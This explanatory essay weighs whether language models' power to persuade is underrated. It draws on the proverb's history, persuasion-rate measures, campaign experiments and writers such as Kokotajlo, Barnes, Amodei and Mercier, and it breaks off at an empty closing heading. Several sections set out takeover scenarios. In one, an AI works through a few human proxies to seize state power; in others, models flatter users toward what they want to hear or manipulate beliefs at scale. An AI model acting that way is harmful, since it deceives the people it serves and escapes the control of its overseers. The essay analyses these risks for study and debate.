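# Is the pen mightier than the sword? Persuasion, propaganda and the reach of language models

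## What the proverb says and what would make it true

"The pen is mightier than the sword" is an English proverb which holds that writing changes societies more than violence does. People now make the same comparison, usually in other words, when they argue about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some think that discussions of AI risk focus too much on weapons and cyberattacks and too little on the power of text. Whether they are right depends partly on how much messages influence people, which researchers can measure, and partly on what "the pen" stands for, since the proverb has never had a single meaning.

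### The line and its missing condition

The English novelist and politician Edward Bulwer-Lytton made the wording famous. In Act II, scene 2 of Bulwer's *Richelieu; or, The Conspiracy* (1901 edition), Cardinal Richelieu, chief minister of Louis XIII of France, is facing a plot to murder him and depose the king. He calls for a two-handed sword, the kind he once fought with, tries to swing it and lets it fall. A child could kill him now, he admits. His page replies that he has other weapons at his command, and Richelieu, who has sat down as if to write, lifts his pen:

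> Beneath the rule of men entirely great
> The pen is mightier than the sword.

People who quote the line nearly always omit its first half, which limits the claim to states ruled by great men. Richelieu does not explain the condition, but a natural reading is that a great ruler seldom needs to fight because his officials carry out his written orders. On that reading, the line does not imply that a pamphleteer could prevail under a weak or brutal government. Richelieu ends the speech by declaring that states can be saved without the sword, but before the scene is over he tells his page to arm himself to the teeth and orders twenty armed horsemen to guard his castle.

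The play opened at Covent Garden in London on 7 March 1839 to a packed house that included many of the author's friends, according to The Spectator's *The Theatres* two days later. Bulwer-Lytton probably did not coin the phrase. Word Histories' *‘the pen is mightier than the sword’* (2020) traces the exact words to a Belfast newspaper of 23 April 1832, which was quoting a London paper on a new society for promoting Polish interests. This is one researcher's find, but it comes with a date and the full passage. The London paper acknowledged that Russian troops had just crushed a Polish rising, but argued that the pen could shame the conqueror and rouse sympathy abroad. This was a poor forecast, since Poland became an independent state again only in 1918, at the end of a world war.

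The idea is older still. Martin, in *The pen is mightier than the sword*, lists George Whetstone's *Heptameron of Civil Discourses* (1582), where the dash of a pen hurts more than the blow of a lance, and Shakespeare's *Hamlet*, where Rosencrantz mentions men with rapiers who are afraid of goose-quills, meaning that they fear mockery by playwrights. Martin also lists a letter in which Thomas Jefferson urged the pamphleteer Thomas Paine to do with his pen what people in other times had done with the sword. Martin dates the letter to 1796, but Jefferson wrote it on 19 June 1792.

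### Argument, command and press

Jefferson was thinking of argument, in which written reasons change people's minds and those people then change the state. Early admirers of the play often took the line the same way. Word Histories reproduces an 1840 article from a newspaper of the Chartists, the British movement for votes for all men. The article cited the line in an appeal for members who would work peaceably for years, not those who bragged of "the dagger and torch". Applied to language models, the claim is that people who read what a model writes come to believe or do something different because of the content. A randomised study can test that, and if readers' beliefs and actions mostly stay the same, the claim fails however much text the models produce.

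Richelieu's own pen works by command. As a minister, he can send soldiers with his signature, but the power belongs to his office, and the pen is one way of using it. In the fifth act, a friar in Richelieu's service tries to enter the Bastille to see a prisoner. The governor points to the royal seal on his written orders, turns down a bribe that climbs to twenty thousand pistoles, and has the friar put out. The governor hasn't been persuaded of anything; he obeys whatever carries that seal, and he has guards. When Richelieu returns to power at the end, he has a duke arrested at the head of the duke's own army by sending a messenger with a ring, and remarks that he needs no parchment.

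On the command reading, a language model's power depends on its permissions, meaning whether people will carry out its orders or machines will run its code. A model that is bad at persuading people could still be dangerous in this sense. Its operators could remove that danger by withdrawing the permissions, but doing so would not reduce the danger from a model that argues well.

The pen can also mean the press, an institution that publishes week after week. In January 2015 gunmen murdered twelve people in an attack on the Paris office of the satirical magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. BBC's *Who first said 'The pen is mightier than the sword'?* described the tribute cartoons, which compared pencils with guns and in many cases repeated the proverb. A letter-writer in a Chartist paper had already used the line in this sense in December 1839, complaining that people who bought the *Penny Satirist* were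 supporting an enemy who brandished his weapon at them every week. A newspaper has influence through habit and scale, and through its choice of what people hear about at all, so it need not win an argument on any particular day. The matching claim about language models is that a few companies take over the role of newspapers, so that a slight slant, repeated over a very large number of conversations, adds up. Checking this claim means finding out how many people rely on models, for what, and whether the answers are slanted.

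Evidence does not transfer easily between these readings. An experiment that tests how well a chatbot persuades people is directly relevant to argument. It is less relevant to the press, where any one message may have a tiny effect, and hardly relevant to command.

### Persuasion and its neighbours

"Influence" covers several acts that work differently, and the plot of *Richelieu* happens to contain most of them.

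*Persuasion* means changing what someone believes or does by giving them reasons or information they can inspect and reject. The king turns against the plotters after he reads their signed treaty with Spain. *Manipulation* means changing what someone believes or does by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. Baradas, the chief plotter, wants a young soldier to murder Cardinal Richelieu, so he falsely tells him that Richelieu arranged the soldier's marriage in order to deliver the bride to the king. *Coercion* means getting someone to act through force or threats of force. After the soldier is sentenced to death, Baradas offers the bride her husband's life if she will annul the marriage and take Baradas instead.

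*Propaganda* means organised messages, true or false, meant to move a public towards the sender's aims. The Polish society in London would qualify if it did what its admirers hoped, even if it never lied. An *influence operation* is a coordinated campaign to sway an audience, usually with the sender's identity hidden. The Russian government would have run one if it had secretly paid for a series of letters to the London papers, signed by invented Polish exiles who recommended submission. Even if every sentence about Poland in the letters was accurate, the government would have deceived readers about who was writing.

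Economists define persuasion more broadly. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2010), a survey of studies on consumers, voters, donors and investors, counts any message from a sender with at least a potential interest in changing the receiver's behaviour. It excludes payment and outright coercion but includes the parts of a message that carry no information, such as the photograph on a loan offer. Its figures therefore mix persuasion with manipulation, so a high number shows that a message worked but not whether the audience learned something or was tricked.

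### Counting the people whom a message moves

For the pen as argument or as press, four quantities give a rough estimate of what a message achieves:

**people reached × share who attend × share moved × share still moved later**

The first factor is the number of people to whom the sender delivers the message. Multiplying it by the second gives *reach*, which from here on means only the number of people who receive the message and attend to it. The last factor is *durability*. Suppose a campaign puts a message on ten million screens. One person in five reads it, 3% of the readers change their minds, and 30% of those still hold the new view three months later. That makes 10,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.03 × 0.3, or 18,000 people.

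Because the factors multiply, the effect of improving one depends on the others. A writer twice as convincing would bring the total to 36,000 if nothing else changed. But a technology that makes text easier to produce also increases the number of messages, and because readers have no more time than before, it could lower the share that anyone reads.

The share of people moved is the hardest factor to estimate. Many studies report a *persuasive effect*, the average difference in attitude between people who got a message and a comparison group, usually in points on a scale from 0 to 100. An average of 4 points could mean that everyone shifted by 4, or that one person in ten shifted by 40 and the rest didn't change. The difference matters to anyone worried about an election or a riot.

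For actions such as voting there is a better measure. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, introduced the *persuasion rate*: the share of people, among those exposed and not already convinced, whom a message moves to act or vote differently. The general form, as DellaVigna and Gentzkow give it, is

**f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)**

where

- f is the persuasion rate, in percent;
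- T is the treatment group, which the sender targets, and C is the control group used for comparison;
- yT and yC are the shares of each group that do the thing in question, such as voting yes;
- eT and eC are the shares of each group that receive the message;
- y0 is the share that would have voted yes if there had been no message.

Support in any group equals the share of people already supportive (y0) plus the share converted. The share converted is the share who received the message (e), times the share not already supportive (1 − y0), times the rate at which the message persuades them. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's and solving for the rate gives the formula.

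Suppose a radio station campaigns for a proposal. In one set of towns 60% of people hear it, and in otherwise similar towns with bad reception 10% do. Support is 46% in the first set and 44% in the second, and we use 44% for y0. The difference in support is 2 points and the difference in exposure is 50 points, so 0.02/0.50 = 0.04. Dividing by the unconvinced share, 0.56, gives f = 0.071, or about 7%. A gap of only two points therefore means the station persuaded roughly one in fourteen of the listeners who didn't already support the proposal. (Strictly, y0 should be slightly lower, because a tenth of the comparison group also heard the station. Solving for it gives 43.6%, and f still rounds to 7%.) The 4% is the "share moved" in the four-factor product, because it counts all listeners, including those who already agreed.

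The rate is only as good as the measure of exposure. DellaVigna and Kaplan studied the spread of Fox News, a conservative television channel, which some American towns had on cable by 2000 and others did not. Across 9,256 towns, having the channel raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. If the audience is everyone who recalled watching in the past week, Fox News convinced 3 to 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican. If it is only the people whose viewing diaries showed at least one full half-hour, the figure is 11 to 28%. The votes are the same in both calculations. (Their original formula also has a correction for turnout, since converting an opponent takes a vote from the other side and bringing out a nonvoter does not.)

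DellaVigna and Gentzkow warn against treating f as a constant. It is an average that varies with the quality of the message and the audience's prior beliefs, so we can't assume that a rate from cable television in 2000 applies to a chatbot. It also doesn't measure how long the effect lasts. In the Fox News towns the gap had not closed by 2004, but the channel was still broadcasting, so the gap could reflect either a lasting effect or a repeated one.

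Counting the people persuaded can also mislead because some people's decisions matter more than others'. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News shifted about 10,800 votes in Florida, assuming that the effect there matched their sample. That was a small share of the nearly six million votes cast, but George W. Bush won the state, and with it the presidency, by an official margin of 537. In Bulwer-Lytton's play, the document that saves Richelieu persuades one reader, the king.

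### The argument about AI

People who argue that AI's power over words deserves more attention mostly don't quote the proverb. They use words like persuasion, manipulation or takeover instead. Baum (2024), for instance, asks in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* whether systems that produce text could do something like take over the world and kill everyone.

The argument that developers and governments underrate the power of text runs roughly as follows. People's beliefs influence how they vote, whom they obey and what they will fight over, and therefore how weapons are used. Language models can write messages that persuade people at least as well as capable human writers can, at very low cost and with each message tailored to its reader. Whoever controls such models, or the models themselves if nobody controls them properly, could therefore persuade enough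 people, for long enough, to do damage comparable to that of a weapon or a major cyberattack. Yet developers and governments give most of their attention to weapons and cyberattacks.

The argument depends mostly on the step from persuading people to causing damage on that scale. Someone can accept that models write persuasively but reject this step because they doubt that enough people will pay attention, that the effect will last, or that much of it will remain once rival campaigns use the same tools. Even a large effect on opinion would not settle the comparison, which also depends on how much harm the weapons could do.

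## The view that the power of text is underrated

People who think that developers and governments underrate the power of text rarely say that text is more dangerous than weapons. Most of them make a weaker claim, that AI could do serious damage through words alone and that too few people are studying how. Their case rests on four premises:

1. Institutions run on speech and writing. A court, a bank or an army acts when someone argues, reports, signs or gives an order. Few people dispute this.
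2. A system that only writes already has access to those institutions, because it can send emails, publish and hold conversations. Whether the people at the other end pay attention is an empirical question.
3. Developers can copy skill at writing as often as they like. This is true of the software, though running the copies costs money.
4. Text written with that skill changes what people do, by enough and for long enough to matter. This is empirical too.

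If all four are true, a system could have large effects without robots or weapons.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026) answers the objection that a program has no body by arguing that it may not need one, since people already do many things on behalf of others they have never met. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He also thinks that powerful AI could take control of existing robots or build new ones, so his case doesn't depend on words alone. He expects developers to be able to run millions of copies of such a model, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. At ten times human speed, a million copies could write as much as ten million people.

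*When and Why is Persuasion Hard* (2024), a theoretical paper, treats the computation needed to generate persuasive messages as a key cost of persuasion. If that is right, a developer can copy a model's general skill for almost nothing but must pay for computation each time the model searches for words that will persuade a particular reader.

### Arguments for any conclusion

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, imagined a system that would let users "input any conclusion that you want to argue", along with an audience, and would return the most convincing arguments for it. Dai feared that people would then be unable to join any discussion without risking their values. Part of the worry is that arguments would stop being useful as evidence. Strong reasons for a claim are normally some sign that it is true, because strong reasons for false claims are harder to find.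 Once a machine can supply equally convincing reasons for either side, readers can't use them to tell which side is right.

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* (2020) begins with this passage and a reply from the blogger Benquo, who asked whether most people already live in such a world. They may ignore clever arguments and go by whether the speaker seems friendly, because that is safer. This would be harmful even if nobody changed their mind, since people who ignore all arguments also ignore the good ones.

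Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, lists six kinds of tool in the essay, which the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, has on its website:

- *Analysers* extend the focus groups and audience tests that political campaigns already use to many more kinds of content.
- *Feeders* choose what people see, as news feeds and search engines do. Kokotajlo thinks that selective reporting is a much bigger problem than fake news.
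- *Chatbots* attract millions of daily users by being engaging, and their owners could later retrain them to promote a government or an ideology.
- *Coaches* never talk to the target. The user hands over the conversation so far, and the coach suggests what to say next.
- *Drugs* that make people more suggestible might add to the effect of a chatbot or a coach. Kokotajlo has only rumours to go on here.
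- *Imperius curses*, a name from the Harry Potter novels, are inputs that make the target agree to a request or even switch sides. Kokotajlo presumes that they wouldn't work on humans but might work on other AI systems.

People also learn to recognise new techniques, and Kokotajlo expects their defences to keep improving. He thinks the tools might improve faster because they get feedback sooner and from far more people. A system with records of millions of conversations could discover a strategy that no human persuader has enough data to find, such as one that works only on one type of person and only if the steps come in the right order.

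He adds that a small improvement can matter a great deal, for example if people pass on a message 10% more often. This advantage compounds, so after twenty rounds of sharing the improved message would reach about 6.7 times as many people as the original (1.1^20), though in reality it would start to run out of people who hadn't seen it.

Kokotajlo's forecast is modest. He expects slow, gradual progress and a decline in how well societies work out what is true, "but not a massive one". He calls this a *risk factor*, something that does little direct damage but makes other disasters more likely or harder to stop, because a society that reasons slightly worse will be slightly worse at avoiding wars and noticing problems with AI. He also expects fewer and stronger ideologies, because the largest movements will have the most money and data for building persuasion tools. He doubts that truth will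 win out once every side has good tools for making arguments, since two decades of widespread internet use don't seem to have had that effect, though this is an impression and he offers no measurements. He gives a 5% chance that persuasion tools matter more than alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

### Time and trust

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluator METR, concedes more to the sceptics. She writes that the effects of existing persuasion on social media are "probably overblown". Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, and the measurable effects of propaganda she found were small, for example one or two percentage points of the vote. She also argues from evolution that people who were easy to manipulate would have done badly in the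 distant past, so strangers should have few easy ways to manipulate us now.

Barnes's argument is compatible with all of that. The campaigns that had those small effects mostly got minutes of a person's week. Friends and partners get hours, and she thinks they have much more influence, though she admits good data are hard to find. Chatbots, unlike human persuaders, can spend hours with every voter. A chatbot that is no more persuasive per minute than an ordinary person might therefore change opinions a lot, if people choose to spend enough time with it.

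Barnes set three thresholds for this kind of influence. For each, she estimated the chance that reaching it would become technically possible at least a year before AI could make strategic plans over long periods. She assumed about $100 million of dedicated effort, which at $20 an hour would pay for 30 million ten-minute practice conversations.

| Threshold | What has to happen about half the time | Barnes's estimate |
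|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuasion | Someone who knows that the AI may be lying talks to it for as long as they like, and for the next few days trusts it more than other sources | 15% |
| Companion | After some months, someone has an emotional bond with the AI, which affects their opinions as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | Someone relies on the AI more than on friends for questions they can't check, and lets it filter the information they receive | 30% |

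She calls these "very made-up numbers". The definitions are more useful than the percentages because they turn a vague fear into something researchers could look for.

Barnes also answers the objection that persuasive effects fade. An AI that has become someone's most trusted source doesn't need to change any belief permanently, because the person will come back before the effect wears off. In the four-factor product from the previous section, repeated contact would make up for low durability. Nobody has to plan this, because a model that developers train on customers' ratings may learn to tell people what they want to hear, which strengthens whatever they already believe. Even so, Barnes puts the overall threat at perhaps a tenth of that from standard alignment failures.

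### The same model in every conversation

Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, define AI persuasion as any process by which an AI system changes its users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intended it. This covers much more than giving people reasons they can inspect. One of their examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's conversational model LaMDA was sentient, though Google did not want to convince him of that.

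People who think the power of text is underrated give reasons why AI might or might not become very persuasive. A model can draft many replies and pick the one most likely to work. It doesn't get tired, and it can be patient with people whom others find hard to talk to. But it has no body language and has never tasted the food it recommends, and people may distrust it because it is new or because of who controls it. Some of these handicaps have shrunk since 2023, now that AI systems can also produce speech and video.

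Burtell and Woodside worry most that if machines end up with most of a society's persuasive power, people's beliefs will depend heavily on the few who run the systems, or on whatever the systems' incentives happen to favour. The market gives only partial protection, because companies lose customers over obvious falsehoods but not over plausible ones. An example in their paper also gives good reason to doubt that anyone could steer the result. Upton Sinclair wrote *The Jungle*, a novel about Chicago's meatpackers, to win support for socialism, but its readers demanded safer food instead.

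Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, voiced a similar fear in a post of 25 October 2023, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*. He predicted that AI would reach "superhuman persuasion" long before its general intelligence surpassed that of humans, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The first part of that prediction looks right, at least for text, because Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, describes experiments in which AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans.

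In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Altman said that most people who think about AI safety worry either about bad people using AI or about an AI that deliberately takes over. He finds a neglected third possibility scarier, in which models take over by accident. The whole world talks to one model, which keeps learning from the world and subtly convinces everyone of something without intending to. The interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he finds people pretty hard to persuade. Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

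Cowen's experience is some evidence against quick persuasion, but a professor sees students for only a few hours a week and competes with everyone else they listen to. A slow, universal drift would be hard to rule out and hard to find evidence for, because measuring a persuasion rate requires a comparison group, and there would be none if everybody used the same model.

Amodei is more worried about people who would do this on purpose. He lists propaganda among four ways AI could strengthen autocracies, along with autonomous weapons, surveillance and strategic advice. He compares it with the fear that the Chinese government could influence children through TikTok, but thinks a personal AI agent that got to know someone over years and shaped all their opinions would be far more powerful. A ruler could use such agents to keep people loyal under repression that would otherwise make them rebel.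 He admits it is awkward to say as the head of an AI company, but such companies could do something similar to their own customers.

He sees legitimate defensive uses for autonomous weapons but calls domestic mass propaganda "entirely illegitimate", though he doesn't rank propaganda above weapons. He also thinks a government might be able to take over other countries through surveillance and propaganda alone. Nuclear deterrence might fail against such a takeover, because there might never be a clear moment when a nuclear response seemed appropriate.

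Amodei offers thin evidence for such strong effects. He points to people who have fallen in love with chatbots or developed delusions while using them, and infers that much better models could brainwash "many (most?) people". Altman, talking to Cowen, estimated that a few users in ten thousand are close to losing their grip on reality. Harm to those users is real, but it tells us little about how easily the other 99.9% would change their politics.

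### A few well-placed listeners

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI with a modest advantage over human persuaders could gain enormous power by working through a few people, without mass influence. The essay grew out of a conversation with a friend, who objected that there is "mostly an efficient market for power". On this view, so many ambitious people already compete for power that few easy gains remain, and societies notice new tricks and push back.

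The author's answer is that individuals have taken over states before. Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte did, so it is possible, and an AI could do it by helping a human proxy. The essay deals with two replies:

- *Even dictators had to work within limits.* The author thinks that their power was enough for an AI's purposes, since they could order the construction of whatever weapons and infrastructure they needed.
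- *They were lucky.* Lenin did fail for years until a war gave him his chance, but an AI could wait too. It could also back several proxies and concentrate on the ones who were making progress.

A persuader's odds are much better when they can approach several people and need only one. Suppose a persuader approaches twenty well-placed people and has a 3% chance with each. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%. With a 6% chance per person, it would be about 71%. In a mass campaign, the same improvement would still leave 94% of the audience unmoved. But the attempts probably wouldn't be independent, because someone who refuses can warn the others. Such warnings are how a society resists persuasion, and the argument holds only if they come too slowly to stop the persuader.

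The author expects the heads of AI companies to be the first targets of persuasion, since they already believe that AI will turn out well and, like everyone, tend to favour what they helped to create. Any one of them controls products that reach hundreds of millions of people. Some of that power may pass to AI without any persuasion. Altman told Cowen that it would be "shame on me" if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive.

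The historical cases are weaker support than they look. The essay picks out men who succeeded, and its author accepts that most people with such ambitions fail. We would need to know whether the men who succeeded were more persuasive than those who failed, and how much their success depended on armies and police. One reader of the essay pointed out that the cult leader Charles Manson used drugs and power games as well as words. Another thought that if everyone had access to a good AI persuader, more people would compete for power and power would be spread more evenly. Someone replied that the owners of the machines might end up with nearly all of it. But one commenter thought that people in AI safety still vastly underestimate persuasion.

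### Deals that benefit the listener

Damon Binder's *Persuasion as Market Making* (2026) starts from persuasion that benefits the listener, whereas the other writers discussed here mostly picture it as working against the listener. Binder argues that the easiest way to get someone to act is to find an action that really is in their interest and show them true evidence that it is. This sets a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be, because an AI that could also flatter and lie would still be able to persuade honestly. Binder expects this bound alone to be well above human level once models are intelligent enough.

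A persuader who knows what many people want can arrange deals among them and take a share of the benefit, much like a market maker. A market maker is a dealer who is always ready to buy or sell shares and earns the difference between the two prices. The dealer produces nothing tangible, but sellers accept a slightly lower price because they don't have to wait for a buyer.

Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, the future president, as Robert Caro describes him in *Master of the Senate*. When Johnson became leader of the Senate Democrats, the post had almost no formal power, and the two previous leaders had lost their Senate seats. Senators got committee seats largely by seniority, so many had seats that suited someone else better. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades and persuaded senators to exchange them. He became immensely powerful, although many senators disliked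 and distrusted him.

Suppose Senator A sits on Agriculture and wants Finance, Senator B sits on Finance and wants Foreign Relations, and Senator C sits on Foreign Relations and wants Agriculture. Each values the seat they want at 9, their present seat at 4 and the remaining one at 2. No two of them will swap, because one would go from 4 to 9 and the other would drop from 4 to 2. If all three rotate, each gains 5. A broker can arrange this without lying, ask each senator for a favour worth 2, and collect 6 in total while leaving every senator 3 better off.

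The hard part is finding the deals. Among 203 seats there are 20,503 possible two-seat swaps and about 2.7 million ways to rotate three. Most would be useless, and no human could check them all against what every senator wants. A computer could, but it would first need to know what people want. Binder thinks people would tell it more and more once it had a reputation for solving their problems. The strength of the argument depends on how many good deals remain undiscovered, which is an empirical question.

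Deals that are good for each person can still be bad for everyone. Suppose a hundred people are each offered a deal worth 3 to them, and each accepted deal gives the broker a little more power, which makes each of the hundred 0.05 worse off. Someone who refuses gives up 3 to avoid a loss of 0.05, so everybody accepts. Each person gains 3 from their own deal but loses 5 from the hundred deals combined, and so ends up 2 worse off than if nobody had dealt with the broker.

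Some of this goes beyond persuasion as most researchers measure it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow's survey excluded payment, and a better committee seat is a form of payment. Johnson's senators also knew that if they displeased him, they might get fewer favours later. Experiments in which people read messages and then report their opinions wouldn't measure any of this, so whatever their results, they couldn't refute Binder's view or do much to support it.

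Competition might limit a broker's power. If a rival offered the three senators the same rotation for favours worth 1 each, the first broker would have to match the offer and would collect 3 instead of 6. People could also use their own AI systems to compare offers and negotiate for them. Binder doubts that competitors would stay evenly matched, because a system that finds better deals earns money and influence that help it find more. This effect depends on how quickly the remaining deals get worse as a broker uses up the best ones, and Binder doesn't estimate that.

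## The view that mass persuasion seldom works

The argument for taking text more seriously rests largely on what a very capable persuader could do. Skeptics of mass persuasion point to what persuaders have achieved so far, which in most studies is little. They accept that words can change minds, but argue that changing many minds at once is hard, for reasons that better writing does little to remove.

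### Open vigilance

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier offers a psychological explanation for why mass persuasion seldom works. He argues that people are, if anything, too hard to influence. He calls the mechanisms that protect them *open vigilance*. People can be open to what others tell them because they check it.

Mercier described the checking in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. People first compare a message with what they already believe. Someone told there is an elephant in the back garden will doubt it, because it clashes with what they know about elephants and gardens. They may still accept a surprising message if it comes with a good argument or from someone they trust. People trust a speaker only if the speaker probably knows the truth and has no reason to hide it. They don't believe even their own brother when he tells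 them to fold at poker. In experiments, when people guess something like the length of the Nile and then see another person's guess, they move only about a third of the way towards it.

The evolutionary reason, from Richard Dawkins and a colleague, is that communication lasts only if both sides benefit on average. If listening had mostly harmed listeners, they would have evolved to ignore what they heard, and speakers would then have gained nothing by speaking. Since humans depend on communication for almost everything, they must have been able to filter out enough bad messages to make listening worthwhile. Mercier infers that our ancestors started out suspicious, not gullible, and became more open as they got better at checking what they heard. He bases this on chimpanzees, which usually pay no attention when a human points to help them find something.

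This argument explains how people cope with the kinds of speakers their ancestors met, and a chatbot is a new kind. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, similarly compared modern media to junk food, which exploits tastes that once served us well. Mercier agreed that there is a mismatch but thought it was modest, since even most overweight people exceed their calorie needs by only about 10%. That is not very reassuring, because people become obese through small daily surpluses, and the worry about chatbots is partly about small influences that continue for years.

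Mercier's account explains why advertising and propaganda tend to have little effect. Someone who sees a television advertisement can't judge how competent the sender is, suspects a conflict of interest and has no time to hear an argument, so they can only compare the message with what they already think. The long conversations with a trusted chatbot that Barnes described differ on these points. Open vigilance therefore doesn't give the same reason to expect little from such conversations as it does from advertisements.

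False beliefs do spread, but Mercier argues that people hold many of them only *reflectively*, meaning that they sincerely believe them but rarely act on them. People who believe that the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, say so in public, apparently without fear of the CIA, whereas an employee who has seen the boss shredding documents will probably be frightened and keep quiet. If he is right, a campaign could change what people tell pollsters without changing much of what they do, though he admits that such beliefs can harm society when enough people hold them. *Book Review*, on the blog Traditions of Conflict, agrees with Mercier that people are not very gullible but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful.

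### What campaigns achieve

American elections are a good place to test this, because campaigns spend heavily on persuasion and can choose at random whom to contact. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 existing field experiments (randomised studies in everyday settings) with nine new studies of their own, two of which were not randomised. The campaigns used post, phone calls, doorstep visits and some advertising. From the existing experiments, their best guess was that contact in the last two months before a general election persuades about one voter in 800. They thought the evidence allowed for one in 175 at most.

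For the new experiments, Kalla and Broockman worked with Working America, which sends canvassers door to door. The group first enrolled voters in online surveys on many subjects, to make them less likely to connect the surveys with the visit. Canvassers then gave some voters a persuasive pitch and others a placebo message, and the group surveyed both again. When Kalla and Broockman pooled these results with earlier work on visits and calls close to an election, the average effect was 0.58 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.50 to 1.66. The best estimate is close to zero, but the interval includes effects of a point or more.

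Lack of attention can't explain the result, because the canvassers spoke to these voters face to face. Lack of skill can't explain it either, because the same group raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia.

Timing made a large difference. Four studies measured the effect of early contact at once and again near the election, and three of them also tested late contact:

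| Contact | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured near the election | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post, state legislative elections | 3.0 points | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television, election for governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Doorstep visits, Ohio Senate race | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Doorstep visits, Washington state legislature | 5.8 | 1.9 | not measured |

Only the effects in the first column are statistically distinguishable from zero. An experimenter who looked only at that column would have concluded that campaigns persuade people quite well.

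Most survey experiments do stop there. Researchers randomly assign recruited participants to see a message and then question them. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 such experiments from 2018 and 2020, in which Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns tested 617 video advertisements on about 500,000 people. Participants watched either an advertisement or a placebo video on a topic such as texting while driving, then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average advertisement moved them by 2.3 points in 2018, by 1.2 in the 2020 races below the presidency and by 0.8 in the 2020 presidential race. The researchers had every eligible experiment run by the testing company, Swayable, so the usual tendency to publish only successes doesn't distort these averages.

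The standard deviation of the advertisements' true effects was about half the average effect, so an advertisement 50% better than average was not unusual. But almost nothing predicted which ones would do well. Tone, emotion, the choice of messenger and the use of facts helped in some elections and not in others.

Hewitt and colleagues expected much smaller effects outside the survey. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* gives a conversion factor of about 100, so the average effect of 1.51 points in the 2020 surveys of lower races corresponds to about 0.015 points in the field. They based the field figure on earlier research into television advertising, so the ratio is rough and may not apply to conversations that people choose to have. Still, it is a reason not to read any survey result as a forecast of votes.

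### What a better writer still lacks

*Misinformation reloaded* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) applied this way of thinking to generative AI. It concluded that fears of more plentiful, more convincing and better personalized misinformation were overblown. Since then, experiments have shown chatbots changing political attitudes by around 10 points on average. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts those results. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks it is difficult to get someone's attention, and harder still to change a view they already hold.

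Cheaper text doesn't give readers more time, so if the number of messages doubles, the average message loses half its readers. Persuaders must therefore pay to reach people, and cheaper writing doesn't lower that cost. Zhongren Chen and colleagues, whom Simon cites, estimated that, including the cost of reaching voters, persuasion by language model costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, against $100 by traditional methods. The saving is only about a quarter to a half, although the text itself costs almost nothing. The company that runs a popular chatbot has an advantage because its users come to it.

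Even attentive listeners have prior beliefs. Kalla and Broockman argue that by the last weeks of a general election, voters have already seen most of the information they care to remember, and most of them can decide how to vote from the candidates' party labels. Primaries lack such labels, which would explain why the canvassers did so well in Philadelphia. A campaign group's mailing in Oregon in 2008 was an exception. It went only to voters who had said in a survey that they supported abortion rights. Many of them didn't know that their Republican senator did not consistently agree with them, and the mailing changed some of their votes by giving them a new fact that fitted values they already held.

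Besides cancelling each other out, rival messages weaken persuasion by making further reminders redundant. Much campaigning works by making one consideration, such as the economy, more prominent, but voters who have heard both sides already have the main considerations in mind. Kalla and Broockman can separate this effect from cancellation because they compared individual voters. An opposing campaign didn't know who had received which message, so it couldn't have replied only to the treatment group.

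If both sides use language models, voters will hear more from each. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, describes a pessimistic scenario in which rivals race to find, misrepresent or invent facts, though he doubts that facts would lose all their value. Such a race could make it harder to find out what is true even if it didn't change election results. The protection that competing messages provide largely disappears in a country where the government silences its rivals. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with competitive media.

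Their argument about demand applies specifically to misinformation, which is already abundant and usually free, yet the average internet user sees very little of it. A small, very active group consumes most of it, seeking it out because they distrust institutions or are strongly partisan. More supply would matter only if many people wanted falsehoods and couldn't find them. Better quality wouldn't change much either, since most people would never see the improved misinformation and reliable publishers can use the same tools. Because reliable content is so much more common, the gain in appeal would have to be 20 to 100 times larger for misinformation than for reliable content before the net effect favored misinformation.

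This is a good argument against the fear that fake news will flood the internet, but it is weaker against persuasion by selected facts. In the experiments that Simon describes, chatbots persuaded people by packing their answers with facts and evidence. A one-sided set of true statements can sway even people who don't want to read falsehoods.

### Small effects and slow ones

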